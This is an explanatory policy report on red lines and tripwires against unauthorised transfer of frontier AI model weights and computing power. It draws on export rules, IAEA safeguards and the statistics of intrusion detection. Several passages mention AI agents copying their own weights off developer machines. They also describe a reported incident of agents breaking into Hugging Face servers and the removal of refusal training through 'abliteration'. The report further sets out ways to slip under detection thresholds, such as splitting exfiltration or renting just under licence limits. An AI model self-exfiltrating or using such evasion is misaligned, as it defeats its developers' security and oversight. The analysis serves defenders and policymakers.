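# Red lines and tripwires for the unauthorised transfer of frontier AI model weights and computing power

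## Model weights, computing power and how each can change hands

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Running one requires its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and computing power (compute), which comes from specialised chips. Governments and companies try to restrict who can get either. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and several large AI developers have published policies on how well they must guard the weights of a dangerous model. Efforts like these need thresholds. A red line is a limit that is itself a violation to cross, for instance by shipping a chip above a certain speed to a forbidden country. A tripwire is an observable sign, fixed in advance, that triggers a response, ideally before anyone crosses the red line. Where to set either depends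 a good deal on what weights and compute physically are and how they get from one holder to another.

### Weights

A language model turns text into numbers and performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the stored numbers used in these calculations until the predictions are good. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns this way. The model's architecture is the plan of the calculations, meaning how many layers there are and how they connect.

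The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter and two terabytes at 16 bits. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. That is a lot of data to move unnoticed out of a closely watched network, but a terabyte fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

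According to RAND, someone who has the weights file needs only the architecture and enough hardware to run the model. The architecture is hard to keep secret because it is small and many employees have to know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

The holder does not need the developer's consent to any particular use. A copy running elsewhere lacks the safeguards on the developer's own servers, such as input and output filters, logs and the power to close an account. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A Carnegie Endowment primer on safety commitments points out that anyone with access to the weights may be able to undo this training, even if no user could persuade the original model to break its rules.

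The evidence that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards comes from open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a process that makes a model stop refusing requests, and found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Many of those are probably variants of the same few originals, so the count is a poor measure of how many distinct models people have altered this way. Still, a thief holds the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open-weight model, so a stolen model would probably be no harder to alter. Fine-tuning and similar adjustments also typically take much less computing power than the original training, according to *Computing Power and the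 Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### Compute

AI developers link thousands of chips together in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Developers use the chips for training, which creates the model through one very large calculation over an enormous body of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce each answer. A training run takes far more compute than any single answer, but the total for all answers can be large. Amazon's cloud business estimated some years ago that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

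Two units recur in the rules, and they measure different things. FLOP counts operations. It is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, in the way that kilowatt-hours are an amount of electricity. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of a chip's speed, closer to kilowatts. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, gives the formula:

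$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{peak multiply-accumulate rate} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

The rate is measured in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second, and it is multiplied by 2 because each step is a multiplication and an addition. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. A chip that does twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP either way. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, Nvidia's newer B200 has 36,000 and the B300 has 54,000. The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs.

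TPP can be used to estimate how long a training run of a given number of FLOP would take. Dividing the H100's TPP of 15,832 by 16 bits gives about 990 trillion operations a second, or roughly $8.5 \times 10^{19}$ in a day at full speed. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required reporting, would then take about 1.2 million chip-days. Amazon's 20,000 chips could finish it in 58 days if they all ran at their peak throughout, but they never would, so the run would take a good deal longer. TPP doesn't limit the total FLOP a cluster can perform, since even a small one can reach any number if its owner is willing to wait.

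TPP also does not measure how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January eased the treatment of some chip exports to China, therefore sets a TPP limit of 21,000 and a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Because the TPP figure is based on the manufacturer's own performance claims, the rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.

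Most AI developers don't own the chips they use. They rent them from a cloud company, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer sends instructions over a network and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as the usual meaning of "remote access", a term that the US rule of November 2026 leaves undefined. Laws written for goods that cross borders are poorly suited to this arrangement. Before that rule, BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, so a company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could apparently rent one abroad.

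### How weights leave

The most obvious way for weights to change hands is theft by an outsider. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them, though against digital systems in general and not necessarily against AI companies. Several are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software, using a stolen password or taking a second copy of the weights from a less protected machine. Others, such as reading secrets from a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions, are mostly available to states. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking but disagreed a lot about physical, supply-chain and espionage attacks, so the list is more useful for identifying possible attacks than for judging how likely they are.

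Those experts did agree that insiders are a danger. An employee may act alone, take a bribe, give in to extortion, or have joined the company on someone else's behalf. The public cases, however, are not exact examples of weight theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites a former Google employee whom US prosecutors indicted over trade secrets, but the material concerned the hardware and software that Google uses to train its models.

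Partners are harder to classify because they start with permission. Cloud hosts, suppliers and the outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities may all need access to a model. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access for such testers, ranging from asking the model questions to full access to its weights and training data. More access allows better tests but also increases how much could leak through the tester. A partner can exceed its permission on purpose, but a loss can also result from accidental exposure, stolen login details, or access that nobody switched off when the work ended.

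A developer can make an unauthorised transfer of a model it owns, because a contract or an export rule may require another party's permission. For example, a company would do so if it sent weights to a foreign affiliate without a licence it needed.

Last, an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere if it has access to its developer's machines. The closest event in CBS News' account is the 2026 hack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents did not copy their own weights out, but the hack is relevant to whether agents have the skill to do so.

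Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, transfers some of the other model's abilities without moving its weights file.

In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. These leaks are known because the weights became public. If a state stole a model and used it secretly, the theft would not be counted, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare.

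### How compute passes

Physical chips can reach unauthorised users through diversion, smuggling or resale. In diversion, a buyer in a permitted country takes delivery and sends the chips on to a forbidden one. This is smuggling if the papers are false. Resale may involve no intent to evade controls at the start. For example, a company might buy chips lawfully, use them for a year and then sell them to someone who could not have bought them new.

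Computing power can change hands through rental, without any chip moving. The customer on the contract may be a subsidiary, a shell company or a reseller that passes the computing time along. The November 2026 rule is meant to cover these arrangements, and according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it applies to both direct access and indirect access through an intermediary. It can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed before the restricted customer began using them.

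The relative scale of diversion and renting is known mostly from impressions. As controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes this mainly to data centres built to rent compute to Chinese companies, probably with some diversion, and argues that few would bother to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from incentives, and the import figures alone don't distinguish renting from diversion.

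A thief can also take compute by breaking into a cloud customer's account or the data centre and running jobs there. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a theoretical possibility, and a minor one because the owner can monitor energy and compute use and remove any intruder they find.

### Countable chips and copyable weights

A chip can be in only one place at a time, and while one user has its full capacity, nobody else does. An inspector can count chips and compare the number with sales records to see whether any are missing. Whoever physically holds a chip can cut off all other users, if necessary by unplugging it.

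Someone who steals model weights takes a copy that works as well as the original. The original stays in place and runs as before, so a count of the developer's files shows nothing missing. If the developer later learns of the theft, it can't recall or disable the copy, and it can't know how many more exist. A rule about weights therefore has to work before or during the copying, whereas a rule about chips can rely partly on finding them afterwards.

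The contrast needs some qualification on both sides. A missing chip is noticed only if somebody checks, and a smuggler who owns the chips will not report them gone. Operators can hide data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings, and an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what is running in it. Weights are easier to protect than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the techniques that researchers carry in their heads and pass on in conversation. Weights are discrete files, so a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers and monitor the data that leaves.

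Computing power can also be used to produce weights. An owner who expels an intruder or ends a lease regains the use of the chips, but the intruder or customer keeps the file containing any model trained in the meantime. The November rule partly addresses this. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence when remote access serves to train or supply models for the restricted companies, as well as when those companies use the chips themselves.

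### What each is worth without the other

A rival company or a state may want weights to save itself the cost of training, which outside estimates in 2024 put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A criminal or terrorist group would more likely want a capable model that doesn't refuse. These uses need very different amounts of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* roughly estimated in 2024 that one running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while a service for thousands of users needs thousands. A few dozen H100s come to less than a tenth of the 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at which the November rule begins to apply. Limits on compute at this scale look unlikely to stop a small group from using weights it has already stolen, although today's largest models may need more chips than the 2024 estimate. The limits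 could stop a rival from using stolen weights to serve a country.

Someone who obtains computing power without stolen weights can use it immediately by downloading and running an open-weight model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some of them on particular tasks. Training a better model also requires data and good algorithms.

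Time affects model weights and chips differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has held, two years from now others could match a model stolen today with an eighth of the compute originally used to train it. The same progress would let a diverted chip train a better model in its third year than in its first.

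## What a red line is and what a tripwire is

A red line for weights and compute is a rule that forbids certain people from doing a certain thing, whether or not harm follows. For example, a developer might have a rule that "no copy of these weights leaves without two approvals". An engineer who sends out a copy with one approval has broken it, even if the recipient was trustworthy and deleted the file the next day.

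A tripwire consists of something observable, a value fixed in advance, and a response that someone has agreed to carry out when the observation reaches that value. "Outbound traffic from the weight store exceeds its daily budget" is a tripwire only if the security team has agreed to respond, such as by blocking the connection and finding out what was in the traffic. Exceeding the budget breaks no rule, and the cause will often be innocent.

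Crossing a red line and setting off a tripwire can each happen without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up two terabytes and the tripwire goes off when outgoing traffic exceeds a daily budget of 50 gigabytes. An engineer who moves an approved copy to a new data centre sends forty times the daily budget but crosses no red line. An employee who walks out with an unapproved copy on a portable drive crosses the red line without sending any traffic. A thief could also stay under the budget by sending out 40 gigabytes a day for 50 days, if the store had little other traffic. The red line would not cover the first day's 40 gigabytes either, because they are not yet a copy of the weights, but a rule that "no part of these weights leaves" would.

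A risk threshold is more abstract. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. For instance, a company might decide that it will not accept more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a theft of its best model leads to a catastrophe. That limit could be a good reason to adopt the two-approvals rule, but a guard or a customs officer can't observe a probability.

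A licence requirement allows an act only if an authority approves it first. For example, the US rule of November 2026 on remote access requires a licence to provide a restricted customer with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The red line is exceeding that threshold without a licence.

An incident report is written after an event and may not describe a violation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, treats incidents as evidence for refining red lines and as possible early warnings. A series of reports could serve as a tripwire, but only if someone had decided beforehand how many reports, and of what kind, would prompt action.

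### Where the two ideas came from

The best-known early list of AI red lines dates from March 2024. Computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao spent two days in Beijing with Chinese and Western specialists in governance, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) recounts. The meeting belonged to a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It ended with IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes that no AI system should do any of the following:

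- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines

The statement does not use the word "weights". It mentions compute once, in a recommendation that governments register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, which would not limit who may have the chips. The ban on self-copying would cover an AI agent that sent its own weights to an outside server, but none of the five red lines would cover a human who stole the same file.

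Tripwires entered the discussion mainly through Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments in September 2024. In an if-then commitment, a developer names a capability and the safeguards it must have ready once a model has that capability, and it delays its work if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In the primer's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that the person might have $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 per cent. A developer whose model has this ability may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, and should not keep the model at all if it can't manage such storage.

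That last condition is a red line by the definition above. Having a model with the capability is a violation only if the model is kept under weak security.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) proposes criteria for choosing tripwires and six candidates. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, fit a plausible account of how harm would happen, require mitigations that are difficult to put in place, and be specific enough to guide the design of tests. The potential damage should also be very high, with either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Two of the candidates concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

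Strong security for model weights is one of Karnofsky's standard examples of a mitigation that takes a long time to prepare. One of his cyber tripwires is a model's ability to raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the top intelligence services, "especially for purposes of stealing future AI model weights". None of the six candidate tripwires is an amount of compute.

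### Capability tripwires and event tripwires

Karnofsky's tripwires are things a model can do. These capability tripwires are used to decide how well a developer must guard the model's weights. Most tripwires for unauthorised transfer are event tripwires, which are signs that security may have failed, such as unusual traffic from a server or a chip that doesn't answer a location check.

Capability tripwires and event tripwires operate on different timescales. A developer tests for a capability at intervals during and after training, and the response may be months of work on security. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer: the developer should act once tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. An event tripwire can go off at any time, and a response that takes a week may come after the whole file has been transferred. An engineer moving an approved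 copy can also set off an event tripwire, and capability tests have no obvious equivalent of this false alarm. If a model has the dangerous capability, stronger security is warranted whether or not anyone is trying to steal it.

A developer needs both capability tripwires and event tripwires, and the capability tripwires affect how it should set the event tripwires. Karnofsky notes that stealing one generation's weights might make it easier to steal the next. If a model that can hack at the level of a leading intelligence service has already been stolen, a traffic alarm designed for ordinary criminals is probably too weak to protect its successor.

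### The Global Call and the place of transfers

On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at the United Nations. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By July 2026 the campaign counted more than 300 prominent signatories and more than 90 organisations. The call mentions neither weights nor compute. Its organisers deliberately endorse no specific red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. The examples on the campaign's website include AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and self-replication. None of these examples concerns people stealing weights or smuggling chips.

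The London meeting came closer. According to The Future Society, participants discussed denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large cloud computing services. That would be a red line about compute, but the unauthorised party would be the AI system itself. They also discussed banning models that update their own weights in real time, which concerns changes to the weights rather than who holds them.

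The gap has a lot to do with how people have divided up the subject. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell contributed, distinguishes forbidden uses of AI by humans, such as mass surveillance, from forbidden behaviours of AI systems, such as an agent breaking into a computer on its own initiative. Copying a weights file onto a drive is neither, since the model may not even be running at the time, and nor is shipping a crate of chips. Both acts transfer the materials for an AI system, which is different from using the system, just as selling enriched uranium is different from setting off a bomb. Only a model that copies itself out fits neatly into the existing categories, as a behaviour.

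The classification matters in practice because the article pairs each category with a way of enforcing it. Forbidden uses typically bring penalties afterwards, while forbidden behaviours may also call for design requirements beforehand. Penalties seem to suit the theft of weights, which is a human act, but rules about weights also need the advance requirements that the article associates with behaviours, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

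According to the article, a red line should ideally have three properties. It should be clear, meaning well defined and measurable. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable and severely harmful. And it should apply universally, across contexts, countries and times. Stealing the weights of a dangerous model meets all three criteria fairly well, although a government may make an exception for its own spies. It is a clearer red line than helping with weapons of mass destruction. The article lists such help as a possible red line but acknowledges that effective advice is difficult to define.

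Limits on compute are much weaker candidates for the universal prohibitions that the Global Call proposes. They can be very clear, since a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is a number, but the same shipment of H100s can be lawful to one country and unlawful to another. Such a limit can still be a red line in national law, where crossing it is the violation.

### What the surveyed experts thought

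The survey by Schuett and colleagues comes closest to measuring expert opinion on red lines. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people in September and October 2024, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average ratings on red lines were as follows.

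| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Different capabilities should have different red lines | 0.97 |
| Red lines should help determine whether to pause development | 0.93 |
| Red lines should help determine whether to withdraw or shut down a deployed system | 1.07 |
| After a crossing, the company should tell its board | 1.38 |
| After a crossing, it should tell an independent public body | 1.35 |
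| After a crossing, it should tell the government | 1.26 |
| After a crossing, it should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |

On average, respondents agreed with red lines in general, but not strongly. They were close to neutral on thresholds based on training compute (0.28). The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds of any type (1.56).

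These answers are only indirect evidence about transfers, because the survey defined a red line as a model capability that is unacceptable whatever mitigations the developer has in place. Someone could easily support a ban on models that design pathogens and oppose a ban on exporting the chips. The researchers acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition. They also note that they didn't ask whether thresholds are appropriate at all, which may have nudged people towards favouring them. About two-thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the survey is a weak guide to what China, for example, would accept.

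### Sharp lines and vague ones

Lawyers have long argued about how precise a prohibition should be. Bodansky (2003), in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, cites the standard American example, two Supreme Court opinions on railway crossings. One required drivers to stop and look, and the other required reasonable caution. Anyone can check whether a driver stopped. Reasonable caution is a matter of judgment, but that judgment can take account of fog, speed and a blocked view.

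One objection to sharp lines is that people will go right up to them. At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H100s come to about 11.98 million aggregate TPP, and one more chip takes the total past 12 million. A customer can avoid the licence requirement by renting 757, though the 758th makes no difference to the danger. The London participants had a similar worry about AI systems that improve AI systems. That process is gradual and has already begun, so any limit would look arbitrary and meet resistance. Ofer Raban argues in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* that vague standards may serve capitalism and liberalism better than bright-line rules.

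The objection to a vague line is that people reinterpret it when keeping to it would set them back. If a rule required "adequate" protection for weights, a company that was a month ahead of its rival and needed six months to improve its security would have a strong reason to conclude that its protection was already adequate. Respondents to the Oxford survey agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44), though these are expectations rather than recorded cases. Karnofsky complains more specifically that phrases in company policies such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leave a lot of room in deciding what a harder test should look like.

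Vagueness can also be unfair to the people a rule binds. Meyer, in the *New York University Law Review*, gives the standard American reasons for striking down vague laws: they may trap people who had no fair warning, and they allow arbitrary enforcement. But precision has critics too. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* contrasts a congressional committee's attack on a banking regulator's "unbridled discretion" with a court order telling the communications regulator to consider exceptions to its rigid rules. Vagueness may even be useful between states, because it can leave an adversary room to back down, as an opinion piece in The Hill advises governments to do.

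The objection to sharp lines seems strongest where the line is a point on a continuous scale, as with TPP, and weaker where the line is defined by an act. The two-approvals rule has no equivalent of the 757th chip, because a copy that leaves with one approval has crossed the line. People can still evade such a rule by collecting careless signatures or by taking something that is arguably not a copy. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, suggests a way to deal with the arguable cases. The drafters describe one boundary within which conduct is definitely acceptable and another beyond which it is definitely unacceptable, then work through specific cases until the grey area between them is negligible.

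Tripwires can also make it riskier to stay just below a red line. A cloud company could, for example, review any customer who reaches two-thirds of the licensing figure, so the customer with 757 chips would at least have to answer some questions. The company wouldn't have to publish this lower threshold, because nobody is punished for setting off a tripwire. A red line has to be public because it's unfair to punish people for crossing a limit they couldn't have known about. Keeping the tripwire secret makes it harder for customers to stay just below it, but also makes it easier for the company to raise the threshold quietly after an inconvenient alarm, so an outside auditor should hold a dated copy of the figure.

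## What makes a threshold measurable and meaningful

A threshold is measurable if an inspector could tell, in time to act, whether someone has crossed it. It is meaningful if crossing it corresponds to a real change in danger. A limit of 1,000 H100s per customer is easy to measure, because anyone with access to the building can count the chips, but the danger depends on what the customer does with them. A ban on any transfer that would let a terrorist group make a biological weapon addresses the danger directly, but a customs officer would have no way to tell which transfers it covers.

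A meaningful threshold would track the usable capability that unauthorised parties gain, but no instrument measures this. Inspectors can count bytes, chips and FLOP, but these are all proxies. Two terabytes leaving a server could be a frontier model or a video archive. A thief can also halve the size of a weights file by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16, perhaps with some loss of quality.

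Training compute is still a useful proxy because developers know roughly how much a run will use before it starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that rules based on what a model can do would be more direct. But developers often learn this only after training the model, or even after releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, some respondents praised compute thresholds as easy for outsiders to verify, while others objected that companies can game them and that they quickly become ineffective. Respondents widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

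### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It can't measure how close a government is to having a bomb, so it measures material. Its unit is the "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For uranium-235 it is 25 kilograms if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if it is not. These figures differ from critical masses because they allow for losses during manufacture.

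The significant quantity is measurable and meaningful because inspectors can weigh plutonium and the amount is based on how much material a bomb requires. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists these estimates alongside goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

| Material | Time to convert into bomb components | Detection goal (2001 edition) |
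|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA could allow more time for detecting a diversion in a state where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In principle, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state needs to convert the material into weapon components. The goals for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium meet that standard, but a state could finish converting diverted plutonium metal about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. So even under the best-established system of this kind, inspectors could meet their deadline and still detect the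 most dangerous diversions too late.

The conversion times assume, pessimistically, that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The equivalent assumption for model weights is that the thief already has the architecture and enough chips. The conversion time is then close to zero, so detection is timely only if it comes before the copying is finished. Diverted chips allow more time if the recipient wants to train a model. As calculated earlier, 20,000 H100s need at least 58 days for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a monthly count could reveal the diversion before the new model exists. But a recipient who only wants to run an existing model can use the chips on the first day.

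Inspectors also have to decide how sure they want to be. The IAEA uses target detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent to choose how many items to check, with this formula:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items on the site, $D$ is the smallest number that someone would have to tamper with or remove to divert an amount that would cause concern, and $\beta$ is the accepted probability of missing the diversion. The result $n$, rounded up, is the number of randomly chosen items to check.

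The formula also works for chips. Suppose that a data centre declares 20,000 H100s and the amount of concern is 758, roughly where the American licence requirement for remote access begins. If that many chips are missing or have been replaced with dummies, an inspector who checks 61 randomly chosen positions has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Six checks give about a 20 per cent chance. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the loss of a single chip, the inspector would need to check 18,000, which is close to a full count. The size of the threshold therefore largely determines how much checking is needed to enforce it.

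A low chance of detection at each inspection matters less if the evidence lasts. A missing chip is still missing at the next inspection, so five independent inspections, each with a 20 per cent chance of finding the loss, would together find it about 67 per cent of the time. Inspecting a developer's servers five times after a theft of weights does not improve the chance of detection in this way unless the thief left traces.

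### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA's basic accounting test compares what the books say should be on a site with what inspectors or operators find there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

$P_B$ is the stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ is everything added, $Y$ is everything removed and $P_E$ is the stock at the end. If a data centre starts with 20,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships 500, its books should show 21,500. If a count finds 21,480, the MUF is 20.

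According to the IAEA, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero where the material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, expressed as a standard deviation, for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. At a hypothetical plant handling 800 kilograms in a period, that is 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the plant sets its alarm for a 1 per cent false alarm rate, a loss of 8 kilograms would trigger it only about 9 per cent of the time. Accepting a 5 per cent false alarm rate would raise that to about 26 per cent.

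Chips are items, so they belong to the easier case. It also helps that inspectors could start their records near the factory. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

Chip running time is more like the powders and liquids. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier checks parts of the register, for example by re-running some of the declared work, and then works out whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. The unexplained hours correspond to MUF. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has 7.3 million chip-days in a year, and a $10^{26}$ FLOP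 run needs about 1.2 million at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for about 84 per cent of the year, or about 92 per cent if the run could use 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed. Real runs fall short of full speed, so these figures are cautious. However, Scher and Thiergart consider the checking difficult, partly because both sides would need to trust the data centre where the verifier re-runs the work.

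Copying model weights leaves no discrepancy equivalent to the IAEA's "material unaccounted for" (MUF). In the IAEA's terms, a thief who copies a file produces an undeclared item and then removes it. The books omit both changes, which cancel out, so MUF is zero. The developer can log all the data that leaves, but can't detect a false entry by checking what remains on the server. With chips, a false shipping record eventually conflicts with the number on the racks.

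### Rare thefts and frequent alarms

A tripwire for weights must distinguish theft from ordinary transfers. Suppose that a company's computers make a million outbound transfers a day and a detector flags 0.01 per cent of the innocent ones. That makes 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If there is one real theft a year and the detector catches it with one alarm, an analyst who opens an alarm at random has less than a 0.003 per cent chance of finding the theft.

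A detector that correctly clears 99.99 per cent of innocent transfers can still raise mostly false alarms, because so few transfers are unauthorised. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that for this reason the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance. Axelsson's later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the rate needed may sometimes be unattainably low. In this example, for an alarm to be as likely true as false, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent transfer in 365 million.

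The IAEA can work with a false alarm probability of around 1 per cent because it runs relatively few tests. At that rate, an inspectorate that ran 100 tests a year would expect one false alarm, while a system that checked a million transfers a day would produce 10,000 daily.

A second detector can greatly reduce false alarms. If the company responds only when both detectors flag a transfer, the number of false alarms left depends on how often the second detector also flags transfers that the first flagged by mistake.

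| Second check | False alarms a year |
|---|---|
| None | 36,500 |
| Independent, wrongly flags 1 in 100 innocent transfers | 365 |
| Independent, wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 innocent transfers | about 4 |
| Not independent, repeats half of the first detector's mistakes | 18,250 |

Even a mediocre second detector cuts false alarms to one a day if it is independent of the first, and a small team can manage that. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If one detector flags unusually large transfers and the other flags unfamiliar destinations, an engineer moving backups to a new data centre will set off both. Requiring both detectors to agree also means that a theft goes undetected if either one misses it. If each independently catches 90 per cent of thefts, both will flag only 81 per cent.

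The company can also reduce the number of transfers it has to judge. If it keeps the weights on a separate store that makes only 100 outbound transfers a day, the original detector alone produces about four false alarms a year. This seems more promising than searching for a nearly perfect detector, although it does nothing about a copy that someone has already moved to a less protected machine.

Someone still has to respond to the alarms that remain. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly, but a detector is useless if people ignore its signals. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting is risky with model weights, because a two-terabyte file can be sent out over a fast connection in an afternoon. A company could instead pause flagged transfers automatically while someone checks them, since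 a short delay to an innocent transfer usually does little harm.

Alarms about chips are easier to resolve than alarms about weights. The IAEA uses cameras and tamper-evident seals alongside its accounts of nuclear material, often in pairs where the material is difficult to measure again. A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, so inspectors check the material itself. They can do the same with a rack of chips. After a suspicious transfer from a weight store, the developer can check only the record of the transfer and whatever it can find at the destination.

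### Splitting, drift and gaming

A threshold that works at first can fail later. The most direct way around it is to split a transfer into parts that each stay below the limit. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for a state's removal of nuclear material in small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. Its accountants look at trends and add up the unexplained differences from several periods, because small losses may be visible only in the total.

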